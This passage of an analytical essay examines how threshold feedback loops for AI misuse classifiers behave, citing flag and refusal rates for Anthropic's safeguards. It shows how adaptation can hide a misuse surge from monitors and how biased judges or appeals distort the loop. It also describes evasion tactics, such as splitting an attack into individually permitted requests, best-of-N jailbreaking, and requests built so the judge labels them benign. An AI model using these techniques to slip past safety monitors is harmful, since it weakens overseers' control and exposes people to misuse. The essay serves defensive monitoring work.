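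One repair is to replace the total with a ranked value, such as the second-highest of the 32 readings, which a single strong echo barely affects. In Weinberg's tests, detection with this version suffered less from interference but was slightly worse without any. The engineer also has to guess how many interfering targets to expect. Engineers are still refining such repairs after some 60 years. In *CT-CFAR*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that averages which discard the highest and lowest readings need similar advance knowledge. Their method separates strong echoes from the background and removes detected targets before it sets the threshold.

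For a misuse classifier, the equivalent would be to set the threshold on traffic that is almost free of misuse, which recent traffic isn't during a surge of misuse. Radar can also infer a one-in-10,000 threshold from only 32 readings because engineers assume they know the shape of the clutter's distribution. Text classifiers lack this advantage because benign scores have no agreed distribution. Even in radar, the assumption failed when resolution improved. According to Weinberg, the clutter's distribution changed so much that older detectors either no longer held their false-alarm rate or missed too many targets.

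### What developers measure

Most rates that developers publish for live traffic are flag rates, although they don't always call them that. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat conversations to calibrate three of these systems to a refusal rate of 0.1%. On Anthropic's production traffic:

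- An older design, with separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, refused 0.073%.
- A single classifier that reads the output in the context of the input refused 0.038%.
- A two-stage system refused 0.036%. Here the 0.1% calibration applied to the second classifier on its own, so the first stage may have removed some refusals.

The paper counts refusals without separating benign exchanges from harmful ones, so all of these are flag rates. If scores were normally distributed, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between WildChat and production traffic would lower the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.036%. A flag-rate loop with a 0.1% target would have lowered all three thresholds to bring the rates back up. This would probably have caught more misuse, but it would also have added up to 64 refusals per 100,000 exchanges.

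Cunningham and colleagues also ran their final system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting users. It covered a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The flag rate, which the paper defines as the proportion of queries refused, was 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the paper, describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate. By the identity, 0.05% is a safe upper limit on the false-positive rate, but the true rate could be far lower. If 0.01% of the exchanges were misuse and the system caught 80% of it, the false-positive rate was about 0.042%. If 0.05% were misuse and the system caught the same share, the rate was only about 0.01%. Without labels or an estimate of prevalence, nobody can tell which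 is closer.

The summary also calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals caused by the classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues measured by comparing a guarded model with an unguarded one on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. It corresponds to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported in its summary of that earlier work that the increase was not statistically significant. The final system's 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues list for the older design.

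Small samples don't measure rates this low well. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain two or three flags on average. A developer can instead count flags across all its traffic, which is much of the flag rate's practical appeal.

Sometimes the difference between the two rates hardly matters. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which they describe as a substantial false-positive rate. Misuse can't plausibly have been more than a tiny fraction of that traffic, so almost all of those refusals must have been mistakes.

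Measuring a false-positive rate requires exchanges that are known to be benign. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on chemistry questions from two academic tests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, which contains much harder science questions. The false-positive rate therefore depended heavily on which benign questions the classifiers were given.

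They also tested 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat. The model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The 3.4% approximates a false-positive rate, but the conversations were filtered only for being about chemistry, so blocking some of them may have been correct.

A flag-rate loop would raise the threshold for everyone if expert chemistry questions became more common. If these questions made up 0.1% of a service's traffic and the classifier flagged 26% of them, they alone would use up about half of a 0.05% flag budget.

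A flag rate also depends on whether it counts requests or sessions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, and each request independently had a 0.25% chance of being flagged, the safeguards would trigger in about 5% of sessions. Anthropic's figure also includes biology and chemistry requests that it had chosen to send to a weaker model.

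The main figures compare as follows:

| Figure | Measured on | Type of rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | WildChat conversations, for calibration | Flag rate |
| 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% | Production traffic, three systems | Flag rate |
| 0.05% | Production traffic, shadow deployment | Flag rate |
| 0.38% | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Increase in refusal rate |
| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions | Flag rate per session |
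| 1.50% and 26.05% | MMLU and GPQA chemistry questions | False-positive rate |

### When a developer wants the flag rate to change

A flag-rate loop counteracts every change in the flag rate, including changes the developer intended. Two updates to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 show the problem in both directions.

When Anthropic restored access to the model after suspending it, a new cybersecurity classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted the extra flags in exchange for stronger protection. A feedback loop that held the flag rate at its old level would have raised the threshold and removed some of that protection.

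The August update to the biology classifier instead reduced how often requests were switched to a weaker model. The older classifier had a wide safety margin, meaning it was set to block requests that were very likely benign. Anthropic narrowed that margin and checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. A flag-rate loop would have lowered the threshold until the old number of switches returned, and users would have seen no benefit. The developer therefore has to choose a new target whenever it changes the classifier or the policy.

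The August update also shows why a lower flag rate is ambiguous evidence of improvement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic said in September that it had "improved our safeguards", it meant that users would be less likely to trigger them. Raising a classifier's threshold has the same effect. Anthropic's August test for harmful content distinguishes a better classifier from a more lenient one.

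### Adaptation can hide drift

A separate monitor that watches the flag rate would have little evidence of a surge to report to the developer, because the loop keeps correcting the flag rate.

In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found this effect in classifiers that retrain themselves. Their main example is an adaptive random forest, which combines the votes of a group of decision trees, updates the trees with each new example and replaces outdated ones. They ran it alongside a monitor that adds up errors above the normal rate and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

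In one simulation, an abrupt change in the data raised the classifier's error rate by 33 percentage points. With a high alarm limit, the monitor missed the change in all 100 runs because the classifier adapted before enough errors had accumulated. When the classifier, a forest of decision trees, was prevented from replacing trees, the monitor detected the change in 49 of 100 runs. It missed the other 51 because the existing trees still learned from new examples.

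Bigger changes could be harder to detect. With a lower alarm limit, the monitor missed about 8% of the 33-point jumps but 96% of the 50-point jumps, which the classifier corrected faster. On simulated financial data, it caught none of the 1,080 changes with the adaptive forest, but 913 of them with a version that had no internal drift detectors to trigger replacements. That version was about 24 points less accurate after the most severe change.

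These experiments used decision trees, true labels and mostly abrupt changes, so the percentages don't transfer to a threshold loop. The mechanism still applies, because a threshold loop's errors add up to only the distance the threshold moves divided by the gain. In the surge example, the threshold rises by 0.91, so the whole surge produces only about 91 more flags than the target allows with a gain of 0.01, and about nine with a gain of 0.1. A fixed threshold would produce about 15,000 extra flags per million exchanges for as long as the surge lasted.

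At a million exchanges a day, the loop's target is 10,000 flags. With a fixed threshold and stable traffic, chance alone would move the daily count by about 100, so an extra 91 flags would not stand out.

The evidence remains in the threshold, where a move of 0.91 is easy to see if someone plots it. Minato and colleagues suggest instead delaying adaptation until the monitor has raised an alarm, but they have not tested this. For a misuse classifier, the delay would leave false positives uncorrected while the monitor gathered evidence.

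### When to use a flag-rate loop

The best argument for a flag-rate loop is that it makes the workload predictable. If reviewers can read 10,000 flagged exchanges a day, a 1% target on a million exchanges gives them that many. In the surge example, a fixed threshold would send them 25,000.

Holding the flag rate at 1% also keeps the average false-positive rate at or below about 1%, however misuse changes, because the flag rate is a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues list low false-positive rates among the conditions for practical deployment, since refusals frustrate legitimate users. But a flag-rate loop does not keep recall from falling.

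A flag-rate target is best suited to a loose threshold whose flags only trigger a further check. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a month of traffic, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. Holding that share steady is useful because it determines much of how much compute the system uses. The share is also large compared with any likely prevalence of misuse. With the same hypothetical score distributions, a surge from 0.1% to 2% misuse would lower the first stage's recall only from 94% to 92% at a 5.5% target, compared with a drop from 80% to 47% at the 1% target.

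A threshold that directly triggers refusals needs more protection, such as an alarm that goes off when the threshold moves further than usual. In the surge example with a gain of 0.01, the threshold normally varies by about 0.04 in either direction. An alarm set at 0.25 above the usual value would rarely go off by chance, but the surge would trigger it after about 2,200 exchanges, when recall would have fallen only to 72%.

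The developer can't tell from the alarm why the threshold moved. If benign scores had drifted up by about 0.92, the loop would also have moved the threshold to 3.27. But in a sample of 20 flagged exchanges, about 19 would be misuse after the surge and only about one after the benign drift. So even a loop that runs without labels needs someone to read a few flagged exchanges when the alarm goes off.

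The developer can also limit how far the threshold may move without approval. With a limit of 0.25, the surge would visibly raise the flag rate, to 1.9%, and recall would stay at 72%. But the same limit also blocks useful corrections. If benign scores drifted up by half a standard deviation, the threshold would move only half as far as needed. The false-positive rate would rise to about 1.8% and stay there until someone checked the flags and approved a higher threshold.

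## Which labels each half of the error signal needs

Reviewers can read flagged exchanges to find false positives as well as to explain an alarm. If they label every flagged exchange, they find every false positive, because an unflagged exchange can't be one.

The denominator of the false-positive rate is the number of benign exchanges, which nobody can count exactly without labelling all traffic. But when misuse is rare, almost every exchange is benign, so the total number of exchanges can be used instead. In the first example, 999,900 of the million exchanges were benign, and dividing by the full million would change the rate by one part in 10,000.

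Misses are the opposite case. Every missed misuse exchange is unflagged, so labels on flags reveal none of them.

### A loop that labels only the flags

The update rule can stay the same if the loop treats every unflagged exchange as benign. The table compares this loop with the two from earlier sections. η is the gain and α is the target, which is a flag rate for the loop without labels.

| Exchange | Labels on everything | Labels on flags only | No labels |
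|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, flagged | Up η(1 − α) | Up η(1 − α) | Up η(1 − α) |
| Misuse, flagged | No change | No change | Up η(1 − α) |
| Benign, not flagged | Down ηα | Down ηα | Down ηα |
| Misuse, not flagged | No change | Down ηα | Down ηα |

Labelling only the flagged exchanges introduces one error, which is that the loop slightly lowers the threshold after each misuse exchange the classifier misses, when it should leave the threshold unchanged. The loop without labels makes the same error, but it also raises the threshold each time the classifier catches misuse. With a 0.05% target, each of these increases is about 2,000 times as large as each decrease.

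The loop settles where the upward and downward steps balance on average:

(1 − prevalence) × FPR × (1 − α) = α × [(1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR) + prevalence × (1 − recall)]

Here FPR is the false-positive rate. The terms containing α × FPR cancel, which leaves

FPR = α × [1 + prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − prevalence)]

The fraction is the number of missed misuse exchanges divided by the number of benign ones. If 1% of exchanges are misuse and the classifier catches half of them, the false-positive rate settles at 0.05025% instead of 0.05%, which is about 0.5% too high in relative terms. Even if misuse reached 30% of traffic and the classifier still caught half, the rate would settle at only about 0.061%.

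The error is also in a fairly safe direction, since missed misuse makes the loop flag slightly more. In the earlier surge example, a loop that had labels on flags and held the original false-positive rate of 0.92% would lower its threshold by less than 0.002. Recall would stay at 80%, instead of falling to 47% as it did without labels.

The long-run guarantee also holds here, with every exchange counted except confirmed misuse. The worst-case bound requires about two million exchanges, but reviewers read only the flagged ones, about 1,160 at the rates in the first example.

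All of this assumes that reviewers label every flag, promptly and correctly.

### Measuring the false-positive rate

Labelling only flagged exchanges also measures the rate with the fewest labels. Estimating a 0.05% false-positive rate with a standard error of 20% of its value takes about 25 false positives, because the relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root. Finding 25 by labelling random traffic takes about 50,000 labels. The classifier in the first example would flag about 29 of those 50,000 exchanges, and labelling just those 29 would give the same estimate.

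The developer must divide the number of false positives by total traffic, not by the number of exchanges labelled benign. When only flagged exchanges have labels, every exchange labelled benign is a false positive, so dividing by that number gives a rate of 100%.

Medical researchers call a milder form of this mistake verification bias. It arises because doctors tend to order a definitive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive. Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) gives an example with 1,000 people and a test that has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If doctors verify every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, the verified cases alone give 98% recall and a 53% false-positive rate. Precision is still correct, at 47%, because it depends only on the positive results, all of which were verified.

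The usual correction weights each verified case by one divided by its probability of verification, so each verified negative in this example counts ten times. Alonzo reports a hospital study of a heart test in which doctors verified 62.5% of positive results and 6.9% of negative ones. The correction reduced estimated recall from 74% to 24%.

Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, discusses the extreme case in which doctors verify no negatives at all, and concludes that neither recall nor the false-positive rate can then be estimated. That seems to rule out the loop above. But Broemeling shows that one can still estimate the share of all patients who are healthy and test positive, which equals

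(1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

In medicine, prevalence can be high enough to make this a poor substitute. Broemeling's hypothetical example has 82 patients, 21 of whom tested negative on both a CT and an MRI scan and have no verified diagnosis. Depending on how many of the 21 have cancer, the CT scan's false-positive rate could be from 28% to 50%. For a misuse classifier, a developer who knows only that at most 1% of exchanges are misuse can determine the false-positive rate to within about 1% of its value.

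### What labelled flags leave out

Low prevalence doesn't make recall easier to estimate. If reviewers confirm 80 misuse exchanges among the flags from a million exchanges, the classifier may have caught 80 of 100 misuse exchanges or 80 of 800. The labels on the flags are the same in both cases, but recall is 80% in the first and 10% in the second.

Labelled flags still allow us to compare the recall of two classifiers. According to *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, the ratio of two tests' recalls can be estimated without bias even when some people go unverified. If an old classifier catches 80 misuse exchanges and a new one catches 100 in the same traffic, recall has risen by a quarter, whether from 80% to 100% or from 8% to 10%.

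The same labels show how much more misuse a higher threshold would miss, since the developer can count the confirmed misuse exchanges that score below it. They don't show how much more misuse a lower threshold would catch.

Measuring recall itself takes labels on unflagged traffic, and a great many of them. For randomly chosen exchanges, a formula from Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, gives

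labels needed = recall × (1 − recall) / (standard error² × prevalence)

To estimate a recall of 80% with a standard error of 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 16 misuse exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 is misuse, finding 16 means labeling about 1.6 million randomly sampled exchanges. At a minute each, that takes about 27,000 hours, and the result would still be consistent with a recall anywhere from about 60% to 100%.

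If all the flags are already labeled, the total falls by only a fifth, to about 1.3 million. The hard part is finding misuse that the classifier missed, because a random sample of that size contains only two or three such exchanges on average. About 8% of such samples would contain none, and the developer would then estimate recall at 100%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable such estimates are. In their example, 500 people have a scan, and 40 of the 400 with normal results have a biopsy. The corrected recall is 77% if those biopsies find two cancers and 87% if they find one. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction. The study found no false negatives, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

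A developer can do better than random sampling by labelling the exchanges most likely to be informative. Marchant and Rubinstein's method predicts which items are positive, updating its predictions as labels come in. It samples the predicted positives more often and reweights the results so that the estimate converges to the right value. This would help a misuse classifier most if the missed exchanges scored just below the threshold, and much less if neither the classifier nor the sampling model could distinguish them from ordinary traffic. The method also assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, so a developer whose traffic drifts would have to keep repeating the sampling.

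### A loop on misses

To hold the miss rate at 20% with the same kind of feedback, a developer would lower the threshold by 0.8η after each missed misuse exchange and raise it by 0.2η after each caught one. These steps balance when the classifier misses one misuse exchange in five.

If only flagged exchanges are labeled, the loop receives labels for the misuse the classifier catches but not for the misuse it misses. It raises the threshold after every catch and never lowers it, until the classifier catches nothing. Treating unflagged exchanges as benign caused only a tiny error in the false-positive loop, but here it removes every step that would lower the threshold.

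Occasional recalibration has a similar problem. Suppose that every week a developer sets the threshold to catch 90% of the misuse found the week before. The developer finds only the misuse that scored above that week's threshold. If the scores don't drift, recall falls from 90% to 81% in the second week and to about 35% by the tenth. Recall measured on each week's data would still appear to be 90%.

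### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave this kind of feedback its name, and computer scientists have studied it since. A learner sees apples one at a time and can find out whether each is good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one. For a misuse classifier, tasting corresponds to flagging an exchange, so the good apples are misuse and the rotten ones are benign exchanges.

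A misuse classifier gets feedback on what it flags. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses spam filtering as an example, but people read their inboxes and rarely check what the filter removed, so a spam filter gets feedback on the messages it lets through, including the spam it missed.

Labels on flagged exchanges would be enough to find a good threshold if some threshold separated misuse from benign exchanges perfectly. The developer could start by flagging everything and, after each false positive, raise the threshold to that exchange's score. The threshold would never rise above the perfect value, so no misuse would get through. But real scores overlap, so the same procedure would keep raising the threshold and miss more and more misuse.

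The standard remedy is to taste some apples that look bad. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance (2020)* describes one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms, which tastes such apples with probability

√((m + 1)/t)

where m is the number of mistakes so far and t the number of apples tasted. After three mistakes and 10,000 tastings, it would taste 2% of the apples it expected to be bad. The equivalent here is to have reviewers read some randomly chosen unflagged exchanges. This is gentler than tasting, because they can read an exchange without blocking it.

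Random checks aren't always necessary in theory. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* describes a learner that works without them, but its guarantee holds only if one of the candidate rules makes no errors.

Raman and colleagues drop that requirement. They prove that a learner can keep its expected number of mistakes within

3√(LT ln T)

of the best fixed rule's, where T is the number of exchanges and L, the Littlestone dimension, measures how complex the set of candidate rules is. For 1,000 possible thresholds, L is 9. Over a million exchanges, the bound then allows about 33,000 extra mistakes.

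That is far too loose for rare misuse. If the million exchanges include 100 of misuse, a classifier that never flags anything makes only 100 mistakes, so it satisfies the guarantee while missing all the misuse. The theory counts a miss and a false positive equally, and doesn't hold either rate at a target. It also compares the learner with a single fixed rule, which may be poor if the traffic drifts.

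In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner chooses the order in which it examines the items. This is possible when reviewing stored logs, but not with live traffic. If no rule classifies every item correctly, the number of extra mistakes still grows roughly as the square root of the number of items. For thresholds and a million stored exchanges, that is on the order of 1,000 extra mistakes, again more than the 100 misuse exchanges in the logs.

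### Prediction sets with partial labels

Conformal prediction comes closer to the problem because it aims at a target rate. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers a search tool that returns a set of documents and should include the right one, say, 90% of the time. If the right document is in the set, the user selects it. Otherwise the user reports that the search failed, and the tool never learns which document was right.

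For misses, each search corresponds to one misuse exchange, and including the right document corresponds to flagging that exchange, so coverage is recall. The developer gets the scores of the misuse it caught, just as the search tool gets the scores of the documents users select.

Ge and colleagues ran adaptive conformal inference on image classification, document retrieval and auction pricing, and updated its record of past scores only when the true label was visible. Coverage fell short of the 90% target in all three tasks.

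Their own method starts by including everything and raises its threshold only as far as a cautious estimate allows. When a search fails, it records the current threshold in place of the unknown score, so the failure still counts. The method reached the target in all three tasks, each 10,000 steps long. They prove that, with high probability, the threshold never exceeds the ideal one.

The proof assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) removes that assumption. The method picks thresholds partly at random, favouring those that have done well, and its long-run guarantee holds even against an opponent who reacts to its choices. Each failure also provides information about stricter thresholds, since they would have failed too. In an image-classification test where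 the scoring function changed over time, the method's miss rate approached the 15% target.

But both methods need a signal when a failure occurs. A user can report a failed search, but someone misusing a model has no reason to report that the classifier missed it. The number of steps is also a problem. Yang and colleagues' test ran for 50,000 steps. If each step were a misuse exchange, at a prevalence of one in 10,000, the test would span 500 million exchanges.

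The false-positive loop avoids this difficulty because it requires only a record of whether each exchange was a false positive. A reviewer determines this for flagged exchanges, and unflagged exchanges can't be false positives. Ge and colleagues make a similar point about the shrinking-gain version of conformal prediction described earlier, which requires only a record of whether the set contained the true label, not the label itself.

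### The price of holding the miss rate

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes the closest published system to a feedback loop on misses. The system looks for inputs unlike those a model was trained on, such as a brain scan that shows an unfamiliar disease. The paper's "false positives" are unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar, which would be misses for a misuse classifier.

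Experts label every input that the system flags, plus a random 20% of the rest. Each unfamiliar input found in the random sample counts five times in the estimated miss rate, because experts check only one in five unflagged inputs. The system starts by sending everything to the experts. It lets inputs through only when the upper confidence limit on its miss rate is below 5%.

How long that takes depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. In simulations, the system needed 1,770 inputs when 20% were unfamiliar and 14,167 when 2.5% were, which is about 354 unfamiliar inputs in both cases. If misuse made up one exchange in 10,000, finding 354 cases would take about 3.5 million exchanges, and reviewers would have to read all of them before the system let anything through unread. After that, they would still read a fifth of all unflagged traffic. A lower sampling rate would reduce the reading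 but make the estimate less certain.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if the traffic doesn't drift. When it does, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from a recent window and suggest starting again if that rate appears to have changed. After a restart, everything goes to the experts again.

The premise that misuse monitoring lacks the labels for a feedback loop therefore holds only for misses. A developer that reviews its flags can, in principle, run a loop on the false-positive rate. To run one on misses, it needs examples of misuse that it knows about independently of the classifier. It might not need many for a rough estimate. If they were representative of real misuse, 16 known cases would give as precise an estimate of an 80% recall as 1.6 million random labels.

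## Where labels come from, and what a biased label does to the loop

Developers have five main sources for labels on flags and for independent examples of misuse:

| Source | Exchanges it covers | Who or what selects them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Mostly flagged ones | The classifier | Reviewers' time, privacy rules, disagreement |
| User reports and appeals | Flags that users notice, misses that outsiders find | Whoever chooses to write in | Few people do, and they aren't typical |
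| A stronger model as judge | Any stored exchange | The developer's sampling | Repeated mistakes in one direction |
| Red-team tests | Attacks written for the test | The testers | May not resemble real misuse |
| Later investigations | Misuse spread over sessions or accounts | Signs of a campaign | Late, and only for campaigns that investigators find |

### How each source picks its exchanges

Privacy rules steer human reviewers towards flagged conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the rules for business customers whose data the company previously did not store. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these customers' conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for a reason such as an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Labels from flagged conversations suit a loop that controls false positives,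 but they reveal little about the misuse that the classifier misses.

Only people who know that a classifier stopped them can appeal. Fable 5 notifies users when this happens, but a weaker model then usually answers the request, so many users have little reason to complain. Outsiders can also report misses. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. These reports show what skilled people can get past the classifier, but they aren't a sample of what attackers do.

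A model can judge far more exchanges than people can, including unflagged ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, describes two tests that used a model this way. In one, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of those sessions than Fable 5's did. In the other, probes picked out traffic about finding software vulnerabilities, and a language model graded it. Any traffic the probes missed was not graded. The card's account of these tests gives no error rate for the grading.

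*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter setting, with AI safety monitoring as an example. A monitor that takes little compute either decides on its own or passes the input to a person or a stronger model, and only the inputs it passes on get labels. The method passes on some inputs at random, because otherwise it would have no labels for checking the monitor's own decisions.

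Red-team testers' intent is known, but that doesn't settle how to label each exchange. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that the policy allows individually, so each exchange looks benign on its own.

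Test attacks can also be too easy. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially everything in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests. If a loop with a 20% miss target relied on that set, it would measure no misses and raise the threshold until 20% of the test attacks got through, regardless of how much real misuse also got through.

Investigators find misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. An investigator who spots the pattern can relabel the whole batch, but by then the loop will have counted the unflagged prompts as benign.

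### Traffic the developer can't read

Many businesses want zero data retention, where prompts and responses are analysed and then discarded (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). A classifier can still run, but nobody can review its decisions later. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began storing these customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse across sessions and accounts. Many firms in regulated industries found this hard to accept.

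In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The data can stay in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use zero data retention until it was ready. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* identifies it as Private Safety Processing.

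The customer's reviewers may well give better labels. For instance, a bank's security team knows whether the bank ordered a simulated attack on its own network, while an outside reviewer would have to guess. But a loop run by Anthropic would need those labels, and Anthropic's announcement describes no way for them to reach Anthropic.

Suppose such customers receive 40% of all false positives. If the loop treated their unlabelled flags as correct, it would count only 60% of the false positives and hold the true rate at 0.083% instead of 0.05%. The developer could avoid this by leaving those customers out of both the count and the total. The loop would then hold the rate only for everyone else and would not respond to a rise in false positives at the banks.

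### When is an exchange benign?

Even a reviewer with full access may not be able to label a dual-use request, one that could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can present dangerous work as this kind of research, so the same words may be benign from one user and misuse from another.

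Developers write policies that sort requests by type. Fable 5.1's classifiers allow a search for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in a compiled program, because attackers more often lack the source code. When a defender asks for a vulnerability search in a compiled program, the flag is correct under the policy even though the defender means no harm.

Model judges disagree widely about such cases. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models label the same 300 questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The share labeled dual-use ranged from 14% to 59% across models, and the share labeled safe from 13% to 81%. On questions about violence, crime and other more obvious harms, every model labeled fewer than 10% safe.

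The same question arises for requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a safety margin even though they are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. In June, Anthropic called these blocks false positives. The September system card applies that term to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes benign requests inside the margin.

Both definitions are reasonable, but with the first, the loop would count the margin as error and raise the threshold until much of the margin was gone. With the second, it would leave the margin in place. A developer that wants a margin has to build it into the definition of a false positive or set a higher target.

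### What a loop would have done to Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards three times between June and September 2026. The last column of the table is an inference about a loop that had correct labels and kept its old target.

| Change | Effect on flags | Likely response of a false-positive loop |
|---|---|---|
| June: a new cyber classifier, after Amazon researchers reported a way round the old one | More flags on routine coding and debugging | Raise the threshold, undoing some of the new protection |
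| August: new biology rules, new training data and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model | Lower the threshold until false positives returned to the old rate |
| September: more precise cyber safeguards, and permission to look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Lower the threshold here too |

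The June classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The loop would have treated the classifier's extra false positives the same way as drift in users' prompts, since both push the measured rate above the target.

Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The later improvements came from new rules and retraining, not from adjusting the threshold. The August rules, which experts inside and outside the company had commented on, set out detailed exemptions for benign uses. Retraining let the classifier distinguish questions about lab results from questions about virology, whereas raising the threshold would have let through more of both.

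The September figure also mixes false positives with interventions in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it once as 60% fewer false positives and once as about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old policy, because Fable 5 wasn't supposed to look for vulnerabilities.

The labels have to change along with the policy. If the new classifier still flags some vulnerability searches that the policy now permits, those flags are false positives. A judge that uses the old rules would label them misuse, and the loop would hold the wrong false-positive rate.

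### A thermometer that reads low

If the thermometer in the heated room reads two degrees too low, integral control will bring the reading to exactly 20 °C and the room to 22 °C. The proof that integral control removes a constant error applies only to the measured error, so integral control does not correct a fault in the sensor.

A biased judge has the same effect on the false-positive rate. If it calls a share m of the false positives misuse, the loop counts only the remaining 1 − m. It settles when

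true false-positive rate × (1 − m) = α

where α is the target, and so

true false-positive rate = α / (1 − m)

If the judge labels 30% of false positives as misuse, the true false-positive rate settles about 43% above the target. With a 0.05% target, this means about 714 false positives per million benign exchanges instead of 500, while the measured rate stays at 0.05%. Changing the gain or collecting more labels from the same judge wouldn't help.

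This mistake makes the classifier stricter. With benign scores around 0 and misuse scores around 4, as in the earlier recall example, the threshold settles at 3.19 instead of 3.29. Recall rises from 76% to 79%, but the classifier also flags more legitimate users.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the judge calls a share r of the caught misuse benign, the loop counts those catches as false positives and raises the threshold. When the judge makes only this mistake, the loop settles when

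(1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate + prevalence × recall × r ≈ α

The results depend on how common misuse is. For r = 30% and the same score distributions, they are:

| Prevalence of misuse | Threshold | True false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.30 | 0.048% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 3.44 | 0.029% | 71% |
| 1% | 4.97 | Below 0.001% | 17% |

At a prevalence of 0.01%, the judge's mistakes hardly matter, because there is so little misuse to mislabel. At 1%, they limit recall to at most α / (r × prevalence), which is 17% here. A judge that labeled all misuse benign would turn the loop into the flag-rate loop described earlier, which raises the threshold whenever misuse surges. An attacker could exploit this by writing requests that the classifier flags but the judge labels benign.

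### Counting appeals

Appeals undercount false positives by a much larger factor. Suppose half of all false positives affect professionals, who appeal 20% of the time, and half affect casual users, who appeal 2% of the time. Then 11 of every 100 false positives lead to an appeal. A loop that counted only successful appeals would let the true rate rise to about nine times the target, even if reviewers upheld every justified appeal.

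The developer could estimate total false positives by multiplying the number of appeals by nine, but that works only while the mix of users stays the same. If casual users' false positives tripled, the total would double from 100 to 200, but appeals would rise only from 11 to 13, so the loop would measure an increase of 18%.

People who misuse the model can appeal as well. If a reviewer believes one of them, the appeal adds to the false-positive count and pushes the threshold up.

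### How accurate are the judges?

The judge's two error rates on flagged exchanges are the figures that matter for the loop. Studies rarely report them, but some published results allow a rough estimate.

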